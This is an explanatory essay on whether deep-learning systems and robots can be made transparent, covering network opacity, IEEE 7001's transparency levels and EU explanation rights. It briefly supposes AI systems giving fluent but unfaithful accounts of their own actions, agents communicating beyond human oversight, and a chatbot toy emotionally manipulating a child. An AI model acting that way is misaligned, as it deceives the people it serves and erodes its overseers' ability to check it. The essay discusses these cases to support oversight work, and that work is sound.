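# Can the decisions of deep-learning systems and robots be made transparent enough to trust?

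## Why the decisions of deep networks are called opaque

Deep learning is a way of making computer programs in which engineers write a procedure that adjusts a very large collection of numbers until the program gives good answers on examples. These numbers replace the rules that programmers write in ordinary software to turn an input into an output. Such programs transcribe speech, write text and computer code, help doctors read scans, and steer cars and robots. Their makers can print out every number inside them, but mostly can't use the numbers to explain why the program turned down one loan application or why the robot swerved. This is usually called opacity. Transparency, its opposite, means that a particular group of people has honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form they can use.

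People have long relied on machines they don't understand. Few airline passengers, for example, could explain an autopilot. Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at UWE Bristol, started from that observation in *The infrastructure of life part 1* (2017), a post on the robotics news site Robohub. He explained that we trust the engineers behind the machine, expecting them to know why something went wrong and hoping they will stop it from happening again. Deep learning puts that trust in doubt because the engineers may not know why a network went wrong, even though they made it and can look at all of it. The easiest way to see how this happens is to take a very small network apart.

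### A network small enough to compute by hand

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total to the next layer. Many units first replace a negative total with zero, written as max(0, …) in the formulas below. A network is called deep if it has many layers between input and output.

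Consider a robot with two sensors, x1 and x2, that both watch for an obstacle ahead. A sensor reads 1 if there is an obstacle and 0 if there is none. The network has two units in the middle and one output:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

There are only four possible situations, so a reader can work through all of them.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
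| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The output is 1 exactly when one sensor sees an obstacle and the other doesn't. The network therefore detects disagreement, which is useful to a robot because it may mean that a sensor has failed. The calculation is also easy to follow. The unit h1 counts the sensors that read 1. The unit h2 stays at zero until both sensors read 1, and subtracting it twice then cancels the count. An output of 1 can therefore be properly explained by the fact that only one of the two sensors saw something.

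A person chose these weights with the answer in mind, but a deep network gets its weights through training. An article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes how a network is trained to recognise dogs. The network produces an answer for each of millions of labelled pictures, and when an answer differs from the label, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this process many times.

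In the two-sensor network, for example, suppose that h2 has the weight −1 instead of the correct −2. With both sensors at 1, the output is 2 − 1 = 1, but the right answer is 0. If the square of the error measures how wrong this is, its slope with respect to the weight on h2 is 2 × error × h2 = 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. The procedure moves the weight by a small fraction of the slope, say a tenth, in the direction that lowers the error. The weight goes from −1 to −1.2, and the output drops to 0.8. A second round takes the weight to −1.36 and the output to 0.64, and further rounds bring the weight closer to −2. (Real training moves all the weights at once, but this example holds the others fixed.) Nobody decides that the weight should be −2 or writes down what it is for. Ted Sumers, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, told Chicago Booth that the process is "much more like growing a plant than building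 a building".

Training might also have ended somewhere else entirely. Here is a different network for the same job:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

output = h1 + h2

The second network gives the same four outputs as the first, but it compares the sensors with each other instead of counting. Both networks score perfectly on the four situations in the table, so nobody could tell from outside which one the robot was using. The difference shows up only when the inputs change, for example when the sensors get old and both read 0.5. The comparing network correctly gives 0, since the sensors agree. The counting network gives h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so its output is 1, and it signals a disagreement that doesn't exist. According to Chicago Booth, large models can likewise reach the same predictions by many internal routes, and perhaps only one of them matches how things influence each other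 in the world.

### Why reading the numbers stops yielding reasons

The counting network has nine numbers, including the constants that are zero, while large current models have billions. Reading a billion numbers at one per second would take about 32 years. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, the philosophers Schuster and Boge (2025) name size as one of two main sources of opacity. They cite Anders Søgaard's remark that people cannot become familiar with that many parameters or hold them in short-term memory while reconstructing what the network did.

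Size is probably not the only problem, though. Two things other than reading the weights helped make the little network intelligible. One was the table, which covered every case. A table for twenty on-off sensors would already need more than a million rows, and no table could cover every case for a camera, because even a black-and-white picture of 16 by 16 pixels has 2^256 possible versions, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros.

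The labels also helped us understand the small network. Its nine numbers contain nothing about obstacles, and they equally describe a staircase light with a switch at each end that is on when exactly one switch is up. The meaning came from what we had agreed to call the inputs and the output. Schuster and Boge name this as the second source of opacity, quoting earlier work by Boge that describes weights as "merely adjustable parameters devoid of content". In a large network, people still know what goes in (pixels, say) and what comes out (the word "dog"), but the thousands of units in between have no labels.

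It is difficult to work out what each unit in a deep network represents by watching what makes it active. Chicago Booth reports that researchers have found single units that respond to unrelated topics, such as legal contracts and medieval history, so knowing that such a unit was active doesn't settle which topic was involved. The people who build the largest systems do not claim to have solved this problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and called such a lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology.

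### Robots in stages, and robots with a single network

How much this opacity matters for a robot depends on which parts of the robot use deep networks. The older way to build a self-driving machine, such as a pavement delivery robot, divides the work into stages. Perception turns the camera image into a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, planning picks a path that avoids them, and control turns the path into commands for the wheels.

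Suppose this robot brakes hard on an empty pavement. An engineer can open the list produced by the perception stage and find an entry for a pedestrian four metres ahead, where the camera image shows only a shadow. Prediction, planning and control then worked correctly, but from a wrong list. Perception is very often a deep network itself, so the engineer may never learn why it classified the shadow as a pedestrian. But she knows which stage failed and what its output was, which is a good part of the explanation for why the robot braked.

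An end-to-end policy is a single network that turns sensor readings directly into movements. Its designers might train it on recordings of human driving or by trial and error in simulation, but they do not require it to produce a list of pedestrians at any stage. After the same hard braking, the engineer has a picture with a shadow in it, a braking command, and a huge number of unlabeled intermediate values. Some of those values may correspond to "pedestrian", or the training recordings may have come from a street where drivers slowed down at shady corners. She would have to do research to find out.

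Engineers still have decent reasons to choose a single network over a system with a readable list of objects in the middle. Such a list discards information; it has room for a pedestrian's speed but not for the fact that she is looking at her phone. Mistakes in an early stage also carry over into later ones, whereas end-to-end training adjusts the whole network at once to improve the final movement.

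Dividing a system into stages also doesn't guarantee that people will understand it. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Creel gives the example of climate models, which scientists assemble from separate models of oceans, clouds, ice and vegetation. To make these run together, programmers add local fixes that have no theoretical motive except that the combined model doesn't work without them. As the fixes accumulate, the diagram of modules describes the actual program less accurately. This happens without any machine learning. A robot whose engineers have spent years patching the connections between its stages could well become hard to understand in the same way.

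### Kinds of opacity

So far "opaque" has covered several obstacles that call for different remedies. *How the machine 'thinks'* (Burrell, 2016), which deals with systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring, takes a sociological approach and separates three kinds of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company or state keeps a system's workings to itself. The second is a lack of technical training, which leaves people unable to understand even well-written code. The third comes from the scale and complexity of machine learning. Creel quotes Burrell as describing a "mismatch" between optimisation over very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Courts can order disclosure and schools can teach programming, but neither remedy addresses this mismatch.

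An organisation may be tempted to blame complexity when the real obstacle is secrecy. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* describes the American health insurer UnitedHealth, which fought for years to limit what it had to disclose about a system called nH Predict. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered the company to produce internal documents, including policies, training materials and details of how its AI review board works. Much of what an affected person wants to know in such a case is in documents like these, whether or not deep networks themselves are opaque.

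Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of training and looks only at systems that skilled people with full access still find baffling. She distinguishes three levels of transparency, and a person can have one without the others. *Functional* transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, meaning the high-level rules by which it gets from input to output. For the two-sensor network, this is knowing that it counts the sensors and cancels a double count. *Structural* transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm, which here means knowing which lines do the counting and which do the cancelling. *Run* transparency is knowing how the program ran on one particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data. An example is knowing that x1 read 1 at two o'clock on Tuesday because there was dust on the sensor.

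Her scheme must be applied carefully to deep networks, as she notes, because a machine-learning system contains two algorithms. One trains the network, and its developers know it well because they wrote it. The other is whatever procedure the network has learned to carry out. When a company says its algorithm is public, it matters a lot which one it means.

Creel also gives a practical reason for experts to care about opacity. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, register about 600 million collisions a second, and physicists keep around 100 of them. Some physicists have considered using deep learning for the sorting because it is faster, but some called the prospect "a nightmare". Nobody could then reconstruct why the program discarded a given collision as uninteresting, and if the program had a systematic fault, the evidence would be among the discarded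 data.

Boge draws a different distinction, between not knowing how a network works, including how training alters it, and not knowing what it has learned from the data. Schuster and Boge treat these as separate problems. AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's network for predicting the shapes of proteins, illustrates the difference. Its makers designed its architecture and training and have used it to predict more than 200 million structures, but according to Chicago Booth there is still no easy way to examine what it learned about the evolution of proteins. In the same way, a reader could have followed every step of the arithmetic on the nine unlabeled numbers without knowing whether it was about obstacles or a staircase light.

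Scholars disagree about whether opacity is a property of the machine itself. Facchini and Termine describe a "received view" among technical researchers, on which opacity is intrinsic to machine-learning systems and a by-product of their complexity. Boge, in a passage that the slides of *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science* reproduce, instead takes opacity to be "relative to an agent", a matter of what a particular person doesn't know. On Paul Humphreys's definition, which Creel discusses, opacity is also relative to a time, so a process is opaque to somebody at a given moment. The relative view seems better because it explains how the same robot can be a mystery to its owner and fairly plain to its engineer, and it allows for research that makes a network less opaque over time without changing its weights. In what follows, a system is therefore opaque to a person if that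 person cannot find out the reasons for its decision, even with every number open to inspection.

These distinctions help answer a question that Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) raised in *IEEE P7001* while drafting a transparency standard for autonomous systems. Is something transparent if we can inspect all its parts but do not understand the behaviour that emerges from them, as may be the case with a deep network? It is not transparent to anyone who wants to know why a robot braked. In Burrell's terms, inspection removes the secrecy but not the mismatch of scale. In Creel's, the inspector has the code and can log every intermediate value of a particular run, but still lacks the algorithm that the network learned. In Boge's, she may know a fair amount about how the network works but very little about what it has learned.

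A full list of a network's weights leaves nothing out, but it doesn't make the network's decisions transparent to people. Schuster and Boge say that a complete description of the model is the most faithful explanation of it, but that it is too complex for us to understand. Any account that a person can understand will omit something, so somebody has to check whether what remains still describes the network.

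### Winfield's proposition, and an argument from it

In *The infrastructure of life part 2* (Robohub, 2017), Winfield made what he called a radical proposition, that it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision. He included driverless cars, care robots and drones, as well as software such as medical diagnosis programs and search engines. He argued that public trust requires transparency, but that it also requires people to know who is responsible.

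The earlier post has a second claim that sits uneasily beside this one. Once a neural network has been through training, Winfield wrote, any attempt to examine its internal structure in order to understand why it makes a particular decision is "impossible". Put the two together and an argument follows almost by itself:

1. We should trust a system with serious decisions only if we can find out why it made them.
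2. With deep learning, we cannot find out why.
3. So we should not trust deep-learning systems with serious decisions.

The conclusion follows from the two premises. Winfield's own advice was similar but slightly weaker. He thought that assuring the safety of systems that learn was hard but not intractable, that developers could avoid the black box by using kinds of AI without neural networks, and that the law should forbid driverless cars with uncertified autopilots. He also worried that certification assumes a system stays the same after it is tested, which isn't true of a system that keeps learning. This problem is easily confused with opacity, but fixing a network's weights removes it completely and can leave the network just as opaque.

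The first premise has long had opponents. Humphreys, writing about scientific computing, held that where opacity can't be remedied, we must stop insisting on transparency and improve our models by trial and error. On that view, a system with a good record can earn trust without giving reasons. Creel grants that the record counts, but objects that there is often no independent way to check a computer's result, and in those cases only examining the process can reveal an error. But one of her own examples favors relying on the record. Doctors decline to use diagnostic devices that give no reasons, even though some of these devices have been shown to reduce mistakes. Their refusal confirms Winfield's point about what people in fact trust, but it may also leave patients with worse diagnoses, which is a problem for a premise about what people *should* trust.

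The second premise's word "impossible" was already strong in 2017 and is harder to defend now. Reverse-engineering trained networks has become a field of research, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that every leading AI laboratory has a team trying to figure out what its own AI is doing. Others want to design networks that can be understood from the start, and Bryon Aragam, a statistician at Chicago Booth, says that even the biggest and deepest network can have "interpretability baked in from the beginning". The laboratories' teams may not succeed, though, and Chicago Booth compares the view they have so far to looking into a house through a keyhole.

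Deep networks may also become more opaque with time, because AI systems change faster than anyone can study them. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, argued this in "A Narrowing Window to Understand AI", published in *Science* in June 2026. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they see two main reasons why capability is growing faster than understanding. The first is that AI systems now help to design and refine other AI systems, in cycles that "can outpace human understanding"; the results stay visible, but the mechanisms behind them get harder to explain. The second is that AI agents increasingly communicate with one another, and their exchanges could drift away from any language or pattern of reasoning that people can follow.

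This is a warning from two well-placed researchers, and TechRadar's account of it includes no measurement of the gap. Horvitz and West propose, for example, that a system which contributes to its own development should also produce explanations and supporting information for people to examine. Their standard is less strict than Winfield's. They argue that people don't need to understand every parameter as long as they understand enough for meaningful oversight, and that even partial understanding is useful if it reveals a risk before it becomes too deeply embedded to undo.

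## What design codes and laws mean by transparency

When Winfield published his proposition in 2017, engineers had just begun to turn it into a technical standard. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, had authorised the project the previous December, and Winfield chairs the working group. IEEE (2022) published the result as IEEE 7001, the Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems. The European Union has meanwhile put duties with a similar aim into binding law. Anyone citing these texts in support of premise 1 should read them closely, because much of the transparency they cover has little to do with the reasons for a decision, and the maker of a deep network can often provide it.

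### The case for a requirement

In the standard's statement of purpose, IEEE points out that engineers can design a system well in every other respect and still leave it opaque, so somebody has to require transparency. IEEE also explains why it is worth requiring. Systems fail, and when a credit-scoring program wrongly causes a bank to reject a loan, it can be extremely difficult to find out what happened. People also have to live and work beside these machines, and will probably make less use of a care robot they find puzzling. And the public needs to know who is responsible for the way a system works, especially when it fails.

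Trusting a care robot too much can do as much harm as trusting it too little. *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots* (Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, 2017) describes patients who fear the robot, refuse to use it, and may not get their treatment in time. It also describes patients who keep relying on the robot after it has broken down because nothing alerts them to the failure.

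These purposes require different information. To find a fault, an engineer needs to know what caused the machine's behaviour. To predict a robot, its user needs only a reliable description of what it does in which circumstances, just as people can predict their dogs without knowing any neuroscience. To hold somebody responsible, a court needs to know who built, tested and approved the machine, and often (but not always) what caused the harm. So the case for transparency is broader than premise 1 and partly independent of it. Even if nobody could explain a particular network's decisions, its maker would still have good reason to publish a manual, keep the test results and name who is responsible for the network.

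Winfield and colleagues cite a survey that found transparency in 73 of 84 sets of AI guidelines, more than any other principle. They add that each set has its own vague definition. The European Commission's expert group, for instance, treated transparency as a combination of traceability, explainability and communication, while the OECD took it to mean that people can understand and challenge the outcomes of a system's decisions.

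### From not posing as a person to giving reasons

In the earliest national guidance, transparency meant something much more modest. In 2010 two British public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and its counterpart for the arts and humanities, held a workshop that drafted five Principles of Robotics. Winfield lists them in *From Ethics to Regulation and Governance*, his written evidence to a parliamentary committee in 2016. The fourth, on transparency, forbids designers to deceive and exploit vulnerable users, and adds that robots are manufactured artefacts and "their machine nature should be transparent".

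Transparency here means only that people should be able to tell that a robot is a machine. A robotic pet with a visible battery hatch and a plain label might well comply, even if nobody could explain why it wags its tail. Using a deep network makes this requirement no harder to meet. Under a separate principle in the list, somebody should be legally responsible for each robot, but none of the principles covers finding out why a robot acted.

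BS 8611, which the British Standards Institution published in April 2016, turned the prohibition on deception into something more like a risk assessment. Winfield stressed to the committee that it is a guide, not a code of practice. It helps designers identify and reduce the ethical harms a robot might do. It lists deception as a societal hazard, along with loss of trust, addiction, loss of privacy and effects on employment. A designer who follows it therefore has to ask how likely a lonely user is to believe that the robot loves her, and what to do about it. The guide has mattered for transparency mainly because IEEE 7001's drafters recommend its method for deciding how much transparency a given robot needs.

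Theodorou and colleagues wanted considerably more. They objected that a maker could satisfy the EPSRC principle with technical documentation on a website, which leaves users to find it, read it and understand it, and some won't manage. They also looked at a proposal that a robot should alert people whenever it judges its own behaviour to be abnormal. That might just replace one black box with another, they thought, since nothing guarantees that a robot will recognise its own misbehaviour. (They did grant that recognising a problem is often easier than diagnosing it. A robot that keeps a model of its surroundings can register that its sensor readings are very improbable without having any idea why.)

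They proposed that a user should be able to request an accurate account of what the robot can do, what it is trying to do, how far it has got, what it senses and how reliable it is. This extended transparency to the robot's decision making. They were also building ABOD3, a tool that displays a robot's plan as a graph whose elements blink as the robot uses them. A developer can pick an element and trace which sensor readings triggered it. This works because a person wrote the plan and labelled its parts. An end-to-end deep-learning policy has no such plan to display, so it is doubtful that it can be transparent in this more ambitious sense.

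### The definition in IEEE 7001, clause by clause

Theodorou and Wortham joined Winfield in drafting IEEE 7001, which needed a definition of transparency that an assessor could apply. Winfield and colleagues described the draft, P7001, in 2021, shortly before the standard was published. They define transparency as the transfer of information from a system "or its designers" to a stakeholder, meaning a person with some stake in how the system behaves. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented "at a level of abstraction and in a form meaningful to the stakeholder".

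Each clause excludes some explanations, as the robot with two obstacle sensors shows. Suppose the robot stops because only one of its sensors reads 1, and its owner asks why. The maker could send her the network's nine numbers, which would be honest and relevant but useless to her. A message that the robot stopped because it cares about her would be easy to understand but false. A message that the robot has passed all its safety tests might be true and clear, but it would be irrelevant to why the robot stopped. She needs an answer like "it stops when its sensors give different readings, and one of them has dust on it".

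The words "or its designers" allow a machine's makers to supply the information instead of the machine, in anything from an interactive manual to the records of their development decisions. That makes compliance much easier for deep learning, because the designers of a network know what data they trained it on and how they tested it, even if they can't interpret its weights. But a company could give an owner information that is true, relevant and clear and still not explain the event she asked about. The make-up of the training data, for example, is "relevant to the causes" of everything a network does, but it may not explain why her robot braked at two o'clock on Tuesday.

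Honesty is also a weaker guarantee than it may seem. The drafters included the word to exclude false or deceptive information, but a sincere engineer can still pass on a mistaken account of what a network did if the method that produced the account was unreliable. Honesty therefore does not ensure that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes the computation that produced the decision.

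IEEE 7001 defines explainability more narrowly, as the extent to which a system's internal state and decision making are "accessible to non-expert stakeholders". Explainability is thus the part of transparency that concerns ordinary people, and an analysis that only a specialist can follow makes a system more transparent but not more explainable. The drafters relied on this distinction when they wrote that deep networks present a challenge "to explainability (at least), if not necessarily to transparency in general". If they are right, experts may be able to find out a good deal about a network that its users never could, and premise 2 needs more care than it usually gets.

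### Five groups and a scale from 0 to 5

Since the same information won't suit everybody, the standard has a separate scale for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. A system can score high for one group and zero for another.

Level 1 for the public is close to the old EPSRC principle. People should be unlikely to mistake an autonomous system for anything else, and the system should identify itself at the start of an interaction. Higher levels add warnings and information about what data the system collects on bystanders. Safety certifiers start with documents that show how the maker tested the system. At higher levels they may need the source code and, for systems that learn, details of where the training data came from. Lawyers and expert witnesses use what the other groups receive, along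 with evidence about the company, such as whether it has certified quality management or has carried out an ethical risk assessment. The levels for accident investigators concern recorded data.

Each level from 1 to 5 is a requirement that a system either meets or doesn't, and 0 means no transparency. The drafters chose five levels as a compromise between making fine distinctions and keeping the levels different enough for an assessor to tell apart. They set level 1 at what a well-designed system of the time would already have or could easily add, and put some of the higher levels beyond the state of the art to challenge designers.

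The levels for users show most clearly what this means for deep learning. The right-hand column is an interpretation of what each level would require if a deep network controlled the robot.

| Level | What the user gets | What a deep network's maker would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | Thorough tests and honest writing |
| 2 | The same as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A simulation that runs the network |
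| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | An account of what caused one past action |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if … ?" | A way to run the network on an imagined situation |
| 5 | Left undefined by the drafters | – |

For a deep network, level 4 is probably easier than level 3. Take a question that Winfield and colleagues imagine a person asking a care robot, which is what it would do if she fell down. The makers could simulate the sensor readings of a person on the floor, run the network on them and report the result. Realistic simulation is hard, but nobody has to understand the network. An engineer could likewise discover the small counting network's false alarm at 0.5 simply by trying it, without ever noticing that it counts. To answer "why did you just do that?" she would have to know what the network computes. (Nothing obliges a designer to do these in order, because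 the levels for users, unlike those for most other groups, are not cumulative.)

A robot that contains a language model, a network that produces text, can now speak a fluent answer to any question about its own behaviour. It would pass an assessment that checked only whether it had a function for answering "why" questions, even if the reason it gave had no connection with what moved its arm. Such an answer wouldn't count as transparency under the standard's own definition, which requires honesty and relevance to the causes. But to check the answer, an assessor would need an independent way to find the causes, and if she had one, she might not need the robot's answer.

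The minimum for compliance is very low. A system needs to reach only level 1 for one group, so the maker of an end-to-end robot could comply by writing a decent manual. The drafters called it misleading to say only that a system complies, and wanted companies to report the level for every group, with evidence. They thought a single level 1 might be enough for some harmless uses, but that safety-critical systems would generally need much more.

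### A teddy bear and a vacuum cleaner

The drafters tried the scheme on two fictional products. RoboTED is an internet-connected teddy bear with a chatbot, cameras in its eyes that recognise faces, and motors that let it shuffle and crawl. An ethical risk assessment finds that a child might trip over it, become addicted to it or come to believe it cares for her, and that hackers might break into it. It also finds that the bear keeps no record of events, which would make an accident almost impossible to investigate. The drafters therefore assume the designers add a recorder before the bear's transparency is assessed.

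The other product is fictional, and in the example it has not been built yet. A company called nextVac makes vacuum cleaners for homes and wants to develop one for hospitals and care homes, so it specifies in advance which levels the new robot must reach.

| Group | RoboTED, as assessed | nextVac's robot, as specified |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2: manual and online visual guide | 1 and 2: manual and online visual guide |
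| Public and bystanders | 1: announces itself as a robot | 1 and 2: obvious machine, with visible cues to its sensors and public information on stored data |
| Safety certifiers | 2: toy-safety certificate and a description of the system and its validation | 3: similar documents and a simulation of the robot |
| Accident investigators | 2: data log | 3: data log that includes high-level decisions |
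| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2: ethical risk assessment | 4: risk assessment, ethical governance and complete audit trails |

Suppose RoboTED, whose scores look respectable, tells a four-year-old one morning that it will be terribly sad if she goes to nursery. Her parents have a manual that warns them about deception and addiction, and the bear announced itself as a robot when it woke up. Its log should contain what the child said and what the bear did next, and a lawyer can establish that the company foresaw the hazard. This information is useful, and a parent might reasonably switch the bear off because of it. But it doesn't tell anyone in the five groups why the chatbot produced that sentence, which premise 1 would require.

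The drafters justify leaving out the higher levels for nextVac. They argue that users don't need it to answer "why" questions, because it has only a few behaviours and indicates them with lights and sounds. They also argue that investigators don't need a log of its reasons, partly because the robot won't learn. That is sensible for a vacuum cleaner this simple, but it means neither worked example covers the hardest case, a robot whose AI is difficult to explain and which must give its reasons. The bear has that kind of AI, but none of the levels set for it requires reasons.

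The bear also shows how transparency can conflict with privacy. A truthful explanation of what it said to the child might reveal something personal about her, and the log that helps an investigator also contains recordings from her bedroom. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and a similar one with security, where secrecy is often the first line of defence. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) likewise describes transparency as "inimical to some security concerns". In *Towards Transparent Ethical AI*, Farooq and Iqbal (2025) add that people might use detailed explanations to manipulate a robot, and that full disclosure could expose a company's proprietary data.

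These objections count against telling everything to everyone, which IEEE 7001 doesn't require. An investigator can see a log that the manufacturer keeps from the public. A company can also disclose how it protects data without weakening the protection much. For example, the maker of a medical system can let others check that it encrypts patient records but keep the keys to itself. Conflicts are harder to resolve when the person entitled to an explanation could also misuse it, such as a loan applicant who learns which answers raise her score.

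### What the drafters admit, and what became of the standard

Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that several of the standard's higher levels require techniques that nobody had developed far enough to apply readily, including ways to answer ordinary users' "why" and "what if" questions and the more demanding tests for systems that learn. The standard contains no detailed advice on how to meet these requirements. The working group also disagreed about whether a plain log is enough or whether people need an explanation, since any system-generated explanation is an interpretation and may introduce errors. Winfield and colleagues also cite research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model, so more transparency at one level could leave users worse at judging when to rely on the machine.

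IEEE 7001's drafters argue that assessing deep-learning systems against the standard is useful even, and especially, when it exposes gaps. This seems right, since a buyer who sees that a system scores zero for transparency to accident investigators has learned something important. But it makes the standard more a way to measure and report transparency than a demonstration that deep networks can have much of it, even though the official statement of purpose keeps a version of Winfield's proposition.

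Researchers have made some use of the standard. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) presents it as a way to determine levels of compliance objectively, and the assurance pattern mentioned above uses a matching definition of transparency. The pattern is a template for arguing that a system is ethically acceptable. It treats transparency as valuable only insofar as it serves other ethical principles, and so gives it a more modest status than premise 1 does. On the commercial side, IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* connects the standard with CertifAIEd, a certification programme that covers transparency.

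There is little evidence that industry uses IEEE 7001, and no well-known product seems to have a published assessment against it. The drafters named application to real systems and specialised versions for fields such as healthcare or autonomous vehicles as two signs of success. At the end of 2025 IEEE still listed the standard as active, but listed no further projects by its working group. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) has published a related specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254, which sets out explainability goals for different groups and for each stage of a system's life, from inception to retirement. Another IEEE group has planned a *Standard for XAI* with requirements that a system must meet before anyone may call it explainable, but in mid-2024 that project had not yet reached a draft.

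### What European law requires

Unlike voluntary standards, statutes bind companies. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act (2024) contains a later version of the EPSRC's fourth principle, requiring providers to let people know that they are dealing with an AI system. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) covers this duty and a newer one, to mark synthetic images, sound and text so that other machines can detect them. Neither duty requires providers to explain why a system made a decision.

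Articles 13 and 86 come closer. Both concern "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI used for hiring, education and credit scoring. Under Article 13, the provider must make such a system transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output.

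Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to ask for an explanation of some decisions made using high-risk systems. It applies when a deployer relies on such a system for a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and she believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Article 86*, Agent Liability EU's guide for deployers, says the explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The deployer must provide this explanation, constructing it from whatever the provider supplied under Article 13.

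A bank that turns down a loan might explain that a loan officer followed the computer's score, and that the main elements were the applicant's income and two missed payments. The bank can check that this is true if the score comes from a simple formula. With a deep network, its staff may not know whether the missed payments made any difference, and they would depend on an explanation method that came with the software. Neither article forbids the bank to use a deep network or requires anyone to explain the network's internal workings as such, and words like "meaningful" leave plenty of room for dispute about how good the explanation has to be.

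Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline of 2 August. The new dates, which also apply to Article 13, are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for those inside products already covered by EU safety law, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

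It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. It is outside the chapter whose obligations the Omnibus postponed, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general date of application stayed at 2 August 2026. On that reading the right already exists. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were also postponed. A bank could therefore plausibly argue that it has no such system yet, and a court may have to settle the question.

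### What a person refused credit may already demand

The GDPR, the EU data-protection law that predates the AI Act, already entitles people refused credit by a machine to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's Court of Justice explained on 27 February 2025 what that phrase means. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's finances as inadequate.

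The judges held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to the personal data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. This position is similar to that of IEEE 7001, under which information also has to concern causes and be meaningful to the person who receives it.

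Dun & Bradstreet had invoked trade secrets. The judges ruled that a company which believes the information is secret must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. This is a fairly good answer to the objection from proprietary data, since an official can examine a model without revealing it to competitors. It doesn't help when a system is opaque because of its scale, since a judge can't order a company to disclose what it hasn't been able to find out.

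The judges also suggested that a satisfactory explanation might show how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Suppose an agency approves anyone who scores 60 or more. A customer scores 52, but when the staff run the program again without one late payment, the score is 63. They can then truthfully tell the customer that the late payment made the difference. They could do this as easily with a deep network as with a formula, because they only have to run it twice.

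This does not necessarily reveal the procedure that the agency actually applied. With both the counting network and the comparing one, the alarm would have stayed off if the second sensor had also seen the obstacle, yet the two networks behave differently once the sensors age. Knowing about the late payment may be enough for a customer who wants a phone, since it helps them dispute an error or apply again later. It is less adequate for a regulator who has to decide whether the model can be trusted with the next million customers, some of whom will have unusual finances that nobody thought to test.

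### Robots, and the humanoid standard in preparation

These rules do less for a person injured by a robot. Article 86 covers a list of sensitive uses, such as credit and employment, and a robot isn't on that list merely because it is a robot. Article 13 will reach robots indirectly. Many robots are machinery in EU law, and the Omnibus took machinery out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime to avoid overlapping rules. According to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements into the machinery regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. Article 13 is one of those requirements. It is not yet clear how a duty to make outputs interpretable will apply to a machine whose output is the movement of an arm.

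ISO is developing a safety standard for humanoid robots, ISO 25785-1. According to the proposal, existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks don't cover the hazards of robots that must actively keep their balance. ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 that falls are the central concern. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, explained in the article that a walking robot, unlike an ordinary industrial one, may fall on somebody when the power fails. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and hope to publish it around May 2028.

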